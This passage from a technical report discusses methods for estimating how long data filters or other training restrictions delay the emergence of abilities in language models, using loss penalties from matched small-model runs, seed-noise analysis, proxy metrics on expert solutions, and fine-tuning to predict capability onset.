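The delay also stops being invariant if performance does not consistently improve as the loss falls. Lourie and colleagues examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that fitted benchmark scores to pretraining loss. After a simple transformation of the loss, scores followed a nearly straight line on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

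One would expect a loss threshold to produce a jump in scores, which makes the onset hard to predict but doesn't change the compute delay factor. If scores fall before they rise, however, a model reaches the same score at two different losses. A developer would then have to specify which of the two to use when measuring the delay, and comparing models while scores are falling could make the one with the higher loss look more capable.

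A task may also seem to show no trend because the range of models tested is too narrow. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one of the two studies with models trained on C4. It showed a clear trend in the other study, whose models covered a wider range of losses. The 39% is therefore better evidence that researchers often cannot see a simple relation than that none exists.

The relationship between loss and task performance also depends on the validation text. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, another web-based corpus, followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 did better at equal loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, switching from C4 to code reversed which training corpus looked better.

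A developer who filters the training data could therefore estimate different delays from different validation texts. If the filter removes some code, for instance, loss will rise more on code than on news. Neither increase necessarily gives the right delay for an ability such as planning an experiment, so the validation text should resemble the task.

### Following an expert's solution

Worked solutions can provide such a text. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) run a model on a solution written by an expert, either a person or a stronger language model, and record the model's predictions at every token. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the next step when given the previous ones, so these predictions contain information even when the model's own answers are all wrong.

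The researchers combined ten measures, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's five most likely, with eight ways of weighting the tokens, for instance by how rare they are. This gave them 80 proxy metrics, all computed from one pass through each solution. They then tried to use these metrics to rank 18 models, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge.

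The ranking based on general web text loss had an average correlation of only 0.36 with the true ranking. A weighted combination of the 80 proxies reached 0.81 on tests not used to choose the weights. The best single proxy, chosen in the same way, reached 0.54, so much of the gain came from the combination. A developer would need models with known scores on similar tests to find good weights.

Web-text loss may be more informative about a restriction than its low correlation across the 18 models would imply. Those models came from six families and had received different kinds of further training for reasoning, which can change their loss on web text in ways unrelated to ability. A restricted model and its unrestricted counterpart usually share nearly everything except the restriction. The low correlation is more relevant to data filters, which change what models learn, than to a restriction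 that slows all learning equally.

Patel and colleagues also forecast how one model, OLMo-3 7B, would score later in its training. They fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and predicted accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at 1.4 million steps, which takes about 18 times as much compute. Predictions from their proxies were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from the web-text loss and 5.5 for predictions from compute.

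The errors that make up the average differ widely between tests. The proxies gave the best forecast on five of the ten, including MMLU, where their error was 0.1 points. On ARC-Easy, their error was 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the forecast from loss. On OpenBookQA it was 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exact. One training run of a 7-billion-parameter model also cannot show whether the same fit would work for a larger or restricted model.

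The researchers did not forecast accuracy on the hard reasoning tests. For those tests, they extrapolated the proxies instead, over about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of the range over which the proxies had changed during training. This shows that the proxies improve smoothly, but it does not show the value at which a model starts to solve the problems. To find that value, a developer would still need some models that already have the ability, or another way to reveal it early, such as fine-tuning.

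In the experiment most relevant to data restrictions, Patel and colleagues used models with 4 to 90 million parameters to predict which of 25 training corpora would give the best results at 1 billion parameters. Their best proxy measure ranked more than 85% of corpus pairs correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Measuring accuracy directly took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to match this, because such small models score close to chance.

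A developer could compare filtered and unfiltered data in the same way. But ranking the two correctly would not show how long the filter delays an ability. The researchers also ranked the corpora by average accuracy over ten tests, and a filter that removes one subject might barely change that average while greatly delaying an ability that depends on the subject. Testing on expert solutions for that ability would be more sensitive, but if the ability is dangerous, writing the solutions down creates its own risk.

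## Estimating the delay from small training runs

A developer can estimate the delay from small models, before either restricted or unrestricted models have the ability. To do this, the developer trains pairs of small models, one restricted and one unrestricted, at several compute budgets. A single pair is enough to measure the loss penalty at one budget, but it takes several to show whether the penalty shrinks, persists or grows with compute. For late abilities, this trend affects the delay more than the size of the penalty measured in any one pair.

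### A matched series

The two models in a pair share their training compute, tokenizer, held-out text and, where possible, random seed. They can have different numbers of parameters, because a restriction can change which model size gives the lowest loss for a given compute budget, as it did with private training. The developer should therefore choose the best size for each model separately.

The developer measures two losses for every model. The general loss, measured on a broad sample of held-out text, gives the loss penalty. The task loss, measured on correct answers or worked solutions for the ability in question, shows whether the restriction affects that ability more than others. For each loss, the developer can use the curve for unrestricted models to find how much less compute an unrestricted model would need to match the restricted one. If the restricted model needs 1.3 times as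 much compute by general loss but 4 times as much by task loss, a forecast based on general loss would greatly underestimate the delay.

The runs should be complete, including the final stage in which the learning rate falls. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu et al., 2026) found that the drop in loss during this stage depends on model size, number of tokens, learning rate and batch size. If a restriction changes the best settings, a comparison partway through training could therefore get the penalty wrong. The team got several complete runs from one long run by keeping the learning rate constant for most of it and branching off a short final stage at several points. Each branch served as a finished model with a smaller data budget. They estimate that this roughly halved the compute their experiments needed.

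*LayerRoPE* (2026) compares its new transformer design with a baseline in a small series of matched training runs. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each design and size, then trained both designs with the same three seeds. The new design's loss was 0.043 nats lower than the baseline's at 58 million parameters and 0.085 nats lower at 134 million. If a safety rule had required the baseline, the loss penalty would have roughly doubled over this range, and a developer who stopped at the smaller size would not have seen the increase.

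### One penalty, three forecasts

Suppose that a pair trained with 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP shows a penalty of 0.03 nats. On the Chinchilla curve, the unrestricted model's loss is then 2.49 nats, or 0.8 above the floor. If the restriction multiplies the compute needed by a constant, the delay factor is

k = (1 + 0.03/0.8)^6.5 ≈ 1.27

at any threshold. If the 0.03 nats are a fixed addition to the loss, the delay factor for an ability that begins 0.10 nats above the floor is

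k = (1 − 0.03/0.10)^(−6.5) ≈ 10

For a developer whose compute grows fivefold a year, these are delays of about two months and 17 months. The single pair fits both equally well.

More pairs can distinguish them. The table shows the penalty at five budgets. Its third column is for a restricted model whose scaling exponent is 0.140 instead of 0.154. The parameter counts assume about 20 training tokens per parameter.

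| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Unrestricted loss | Penalty with a constant compute factor | Penalty with a fixed addition | Penalty with a smaller exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 × 10^18 | 140 million | 3.31 | 0.061 | 0.030 | −0.041 |
| 2.3 × 10^19 | 440 million | 2.83 | 0.043 | 0.030 | 0.006 |
| 2.3 × 10^20 | 1.4 billion | 2.49 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 2.3 × 10^21 | 4.4 billion | 2.25 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
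| 2.3 × 10^22 | 14 billion | 2.08 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.041 |
| Delay factor at a threshold of 1.79 nats | | | 1.27 | 10 | 4.8 |

The size of the penalty affects the delay much less. With a constant compute factor, a penalty of 0.06 nats in the first pair instead of 0.03 would raise the delay from 1.27 to 1.6.

Small budgets are more informative than large ones because, with a constant compute factor, the penalty falls by 0.031 nats over the first two tenfold steps but by only 0.015 over the last two. The pairs at the two largest budgets also use 1,000 times as much compute as those at the two smallest. A developer who already has the 1.4-billion-parameter pair should therefore add smaller pairs before larger ones, provided the smaller models give reliable results.

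A real restriction's loss penalty may have a fixed part and a part that shrinks as loss falls. To separate them, the developer can plot each pair's penalty against the unrestricted model's loss. If the restriction only multiplies the compute needed by a constant, the points fall on a straight line that reaches zero at the loss floor. A fixed addition to the loss raises the whole line. Even a partly fixed penalty matters for late abilities. If half of the 0.03 nats were fixed, the delay factor at a loss of 1.79 would be about 3.2.

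The floor doesn't need to be accurate for this plot. In the constant-factor column, the penalty falls by 0.0375 nats for each nat that the loss falls, so an error of 0.1 nats in the floor would change the estimated fixed part by only about 0.004 nats. The floor matters much more when the developer converts the fixed part into a delay.

### Tuning both models

Small models take little compute to train, but their loss depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate and batch size. Lourie and colleagues tested how many combinations of settings a researcher has to try to get an accurate scaling law. They sampled combinations at random for models with 4 to 34 million parameters, fitted a scaling law to the best results and checked it on larger models. With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, the law was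 clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

Larger models are easier to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying four combinations at random therefore gives a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger one. That is still a loose standard, because if a token averages four characters, 0.1 bits per character is almost 0.3 nats per token, about ten times the penalty in the example.

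Poor tuning can make a restriction look more harmful than it is. Developers often have good settings for the standard design from earlier work and may reuse them for the restricted model. Private training is a relevant example, because better settings there reduced the compute needed by a factor of 5 to 100.

Poor tuning can also make a fixed penalty look like a shrinking one, which is more dangerous for the forecast. Suppose a restriction adds a fixed 0.02 nats, and poor tuning of the restricted model adds another 0.03, 0.015 and 0.005 nats at the three largest budgets in the table. The developer then measures penalties of 0.050, 0.035 and 0.025 nats. These measurements almost exactly match a constant compute factor of about 1.5, but the true delay at a loss threshold of 1.79 is a factor of 4.3.

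A restricted model that is harder to train may need a larger hyperparameter search than the model it is compared with. At 4 million parameters, Lourie and colleagues tried 511 hyperparameter combinations for the older of their two transformer designs and 128 for the usual one, but the older design's scaling law still looked as though it needed more tuning.

A wide search is practical only with small models. By one estimate, a run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million. In a smaller search, *LayerRoPE* likewise tried more settings on small models, with eight learning rates at 60 million parameters and only two at 500 million. It extended the range whenever the best rate was at the edge of those tested. For a billion parameters, it extrapolated the rate from the smaller models.

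Choosing the run with the lowest loss from a search introduces a bias, because that loss is partly due to luck. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the best batch size for a 50-million-parameter model switched between 32 and 64 depending on the seed. They therefore fitted a smooth surface to all the losses and took its minimum, which gave more stable settings. Retraining the chosen models with new seeds would remove the bias from their losses.

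### Variation between seeds

Two runs of the same model with the same settings but different seeds finish with slightly different losses. Ajroldi and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.0027 in the final loss. At higher learning rates or with smaller batches, the variation was up to three times as large. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.0082 over five runs of a 300-million-parameter model with only 200 million tokens of data. In the *LayerRoPE* experiments, the standard deviation was at most 0.016.

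A loss penalty is the difference between the losses of two runs, so with independent seeds its standard deviation is √2 times that of a single run's loss.

| Experiment | Standard deviation of one run's loss | Standard deviation of a penalty from one pair | A 0.03 penalty in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajroldi and colleagues, 50 million parameters | 0.0027 | 0.004 | 7.9 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute*, 300 million | 0.0082 | 0.012 | 2.6 |
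| *LayerRoPE*, 58 and 134 million | up to 0.016 | up to 0.023 | 1.3 or more |

One pair may thus be enough to detect a penalty of 0.03 nats, depending on the training setup. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) provides a fourth measurement: the training curves of a 124-million-parameter model differ between seeds by roughly 0.01 on average. This is close to the middle of the range, though it covers whole curves instead of final losses.

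The trend is harder to measure than the penalty. Suppose the developer trains one pair at the smallest budget in the earlier table and one at the largest, then estimates the fixed part of the penalty with the straight-line method. If the standard deviation is 0.0027 per run, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.005 nats. This is small enough to distinguish a fixed part of 0.03 from zero but not one of 0.01, which would still double the compute needed for an ability that begins at a loss of 1.79. If the standard deviation is 0.0082, the standard error is about 0.016, and the developer would need around ten seeds for each model and budget to reduce it to 0.005. Both standard errors assume that the variation is the same at 14 billion parameters as at 140 million.

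Sharing seeds within a pair of runs may cancel some of the noise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a short first stage on artificial bracket sequences improves a language model. Across three seeds, the ordinary model's average benchmark score varied by 0.5 points, but the gain from the extra stage varied by only 0.2 (1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points). Pairing doesn't guarantee low noise, though. The pairs in the *LayerRoPE* series also shared seeds, and the differences between designs still had a standard deviation of about 0.015 nats.

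The developer should use the same initial weights and the same data order in the runs being compared. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, changing only the initial weights gave a standard deviation in final loss of 0.0076, and changing only the data order gave 0.0072, each nearly as much as changing both. Even a small disturbance is apparently enough to make two runs end at different losses. If the restriction is itself such a disturbance, using the same seeds will help less.

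With a limited budget, a developer also has to choose between more seeds and more model sizes. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) recommends training more sizes, each with its own seed, over repeating one size. In a matched series, this would mean a new seed at each budget, shared by the two models of the pair. A single unusual run could then go unnoticed. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained Pythia models of five sizes with nine new seeds each. Training was highly consistent overall, but some runs were clear outliers. One outlier among five pairs could create a false trend, so a developer should rerun any pair that lies far from the line before drawing a conclusion from it.

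### Noise in task scores

The variation is probably larger for task loss than for general loss. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models that differed only in their seed. The models agreed more on frequent words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words. Larger models became more alike again late in training, but smaller ones never did. Tests of specialist knowledge consist largely of rare content words, on which small models disagree most.

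Task texts are also short and few. Ajroldi and colleagues measured loss on 204,800 held-out sequences of about 4,100 tokens each, with a sampling error of only 0.0006 nats. With 1,000 such sequences, the error would be about 0.009 nats, and most answers are far shorter than 4,100 tokens. Part of this error cancels within a pair because both models are tested on the same texts.

Accuracy is even noisier. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports on 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Their benchmark scores varied greatly even when only the initial weights differed, while their loss on Wikipedia was relatively stable. The noise can be worse near the onset of an ability, where scores may cluster at a low and a high level depending on the seed.

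A developer can find out which tests are too noisy without extra training, by measuring how much a single model's score fluctuates between its last few checkpoints. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with a billion parameters, changing the random seed for the initial weights in ten and for the data order in the other ten. The tests on which scores differed most between seeds were mostly those with the largest fluctuations between checkpoints. On ARC Challenge, for example, one model's accuracy varied by 1.7 percentage points over the final 30 checkpoints.

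The same study compared 25 training corpora to see whether their ranking with small models matched their ranking with billion-parameter models. The small-model ranking was more reliable on tests where the differences between corpora were large relative to the noise. The ratio of these differences to the noise explained about 63% of the variation in reliability between tests. Averaging scores over several checkpoints improved the predictions. For a matched series, the corresponding ratio is the penalty on a test divided by the fluctuation between checkpoints. But the checkpoints of one run share a seed, so averaging them cannot remove the random effect of that seed.

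### From the measured trend to a forecast

The largest pair in the worked case uses 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and an ability with a threshold of 1.79 nats begins at about 1.7 × 10^26, over 7,000 times as much. Lourie's and Ajroldi's teams both found that loss laws fitted to small models hold over a much shorter range, roughly one order of magnitude, and both warn about extrapolating further.

The estimated delay can depend as much on the equation a developer fits as on the data. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted their runs with the standard Chinchilla formula and with a newer one that lets the effects of model size and data interact. The Chinchilla formula gave a loss floor of 1.42 nats, with a standard error of 0.25, and a compute exponent of about 0.133. The newer formula gave a floor of 1.03 nats and an exponent of about 0.084. If a restriction adds a fixed 0.03 nats to the loss and an ability begins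 at 1.50 nats, the delay factor is 34 under the Chinchilla fit and 2.2 under the newer one.

The newer formula predicted the losses of held-out 1.7-billion-parameter models with a typical error of 0.006 nats, compared with 0.017 for the older formula, which supports the shorter estimate of the delay. An error of 0.017 is more than half of the penalty in the worked case. Comparing a large restricted model with an extrapolated curve would therefore be risky, and the developer should train an unrestricted model alongside the restricted one at every budget.

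Fitting a separate floor for each model does not settle whether the penalty is fixed. When Lourie and colleagues did this for the two transformer designs, the fitted curves had the older design overtaking the usual one at sizes beyond those tested. When they fitted a shared floor, the usual design remained better. Both versions predicted results at the held-out size about equally well. The estimated floor also varied widely between independent samples of 128 runs per size. Sampling error alone might therefore lead a developer who compared only the fitted floors to conclude that a restriction makes an ability unreachable, or that it eventually helps.

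Differences between exponents are similarly uncertain. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* simulates random variation of 2% in the loss and finds that the fitted exponent has a standard deviation of 0.02. That is larger than the difference of 0.014 that produced a delay factor of 4.8 in the table. The simulated noise is high compared with that in the runs above (2% of 2.5 nats is 0.05 nats), but extrapolating from those runs by a factor of 7,000 could still produce considerable error.

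### Moving the onset with fine-tuning

A series of losses cannot show whether the restriction moves the loss threshold. For that, the developer needs some sign of the ability itself in models that are still guessing. Snell and colleagues obtain one by fine-tuning, which makes an ability begin at a higher pretraining loss. They fine-tune checkpoints on different numbers of examples, m, and fit the threshold as

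η(m) = a·(log m)^b + c

where a, b and c are constants. Setting m to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for the model without fine-tuning. The researchers fit this curve together with the bent line that relates score to loss. Some of the most useful data come from the smallest fine-tuning sets that still reveal the ability, often a few hundred examples.

They checked how far ahead the method works on the four tests described earlier by leaving out the later checkpoints of their 3-billion-parameter model. The method predicted the onset on MMLU from models with 4.3 times less compute and on GSM8K from models with 3.9 times less, but the gap was only 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. OpenAI reported a far larger gap for GPT-4, predicting its performance from models with a thousand times less compute, but only on problems that its small models could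 already sometimes solve.

A method that can predict onsets only up to four times the compute of the largest training runs can't estimate many delays. Suppose a developer's largest pair of models each used a quarter of the compute at which the unrestricted model gains an ability, and the restriction multiplies the compute needed by ten. The method could predict the unrestricted model's onset, but the restricted model's onset would take 40 times the compute each model in the pair used. The developer might learn only that the restricted model is not close to gaining the ability.

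The forecasts are also imprecise relative to the size of a small loss penalty. Snell and colleagues count a prediction as successful if it is within 0.1 nats of the fitted threshold. On the Chinchilla curve, reaching a threshold 0.1 nats lower than predicted takes four times the compute if the prediction was 2.20 nats, and 67 times if it was 1.90. The method is therefore better suited to finding large shifts in the threshold than to measuring a delay.

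The researchers used the method for a comparison much like the one a developer would make for a data filter. Using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints of the two OpenLLaMA versions, which all scored near chance without fine-tuning, they correctly predicted that the second version would begin to improve on MMLU at a higher loss. The predicted loss for each version was within 0.1 nats of the actual value. Developers can therefore sometimes use small models to tell which of two corpora leads to an earlier threshold, but this is a single comparison and does not give the difference in compute.

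The researchers also tested a harder set of programming problems, APPS. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of them. After fine-tuning the models on subsets of the problems, the researchers predicted that the ability would begin 0.15 nats below the loss of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model with about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). They could not check the estimate because there is no larger LLaMA 2 model.

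### Whether fine-tuning repairs the restricted model

Fine-tuning could hide the delay the developer wants to measure. If a filter has removed the documents that teach a subject, fine-tuning on a few thousand questions and answers about it may restore much of the missing knowledge. For MMLU, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on the test set, about 14,000 questions, and evaluated them on a separate validation set covering the same subjects. A restricted model might catch up after such fine-tuning, even if the original model is still far behind when a user prompts it.

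Varying the number of examples can reveal this. In a hypothetical case, the two models have the same threshold after extensive fine-tuning, but their thresholds diverge as the number of examples falls. The last row extrapolates to a prompt with five examples, using b = 1 in the formula.

| Examples | Unrestricted threshold (nats) | Restricted threshold (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
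| 150 | 2.25 | 2.15 |
| 5 | 2.10 | 1.90 |

A developer who tested only with 4,500 examples would find no shift in the loss threshold. With five examples, the restricted model has to reach a loss 0.20 nats lower, which takes nearly 80 times as much compute on the Chinchilla curve, even without a loss penalty. But if each forecast can be off by 0.1 nats, forecast errors alone could produce a difference of 0.20 nats.

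Repair is less of a concern for a restriction that slows all learning equally. The fine-tuning examples supply nothing that the restriction specifically removed, so both thresholds should move by about the same amount, though this is still an assumption. Snell and colleagues tested only transformers that differed in size and training data, and they do not know whether models with other architectures or training methods have the same abilities at a given loss. They also leave open whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there. In the second case, fine-tuning could reveal an ability that the restricted model has but does not show when prompted.

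A control could help separate these effects. The developer fine-tunes one copy of each model on questions about the restricted subject and another on questions in the same format about unrelated subjects. If the restricted model catches up only after training on the first set, the examples have probably taught it the subject. If it catches up after training on either set, it was probably missing the format. In the medical filtering experiment, further training on other multiple-choice questions, which is close to training on the second set, did not bring the filtered models above chance on medical exams.

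Successfully repairing a dangerous ability is itself a finding, because anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it. A restriction that delays the ability by a factor of 80 under prompting, but not at all after fine-tuning on 4,500 examples, offers little protection once the weights are public.
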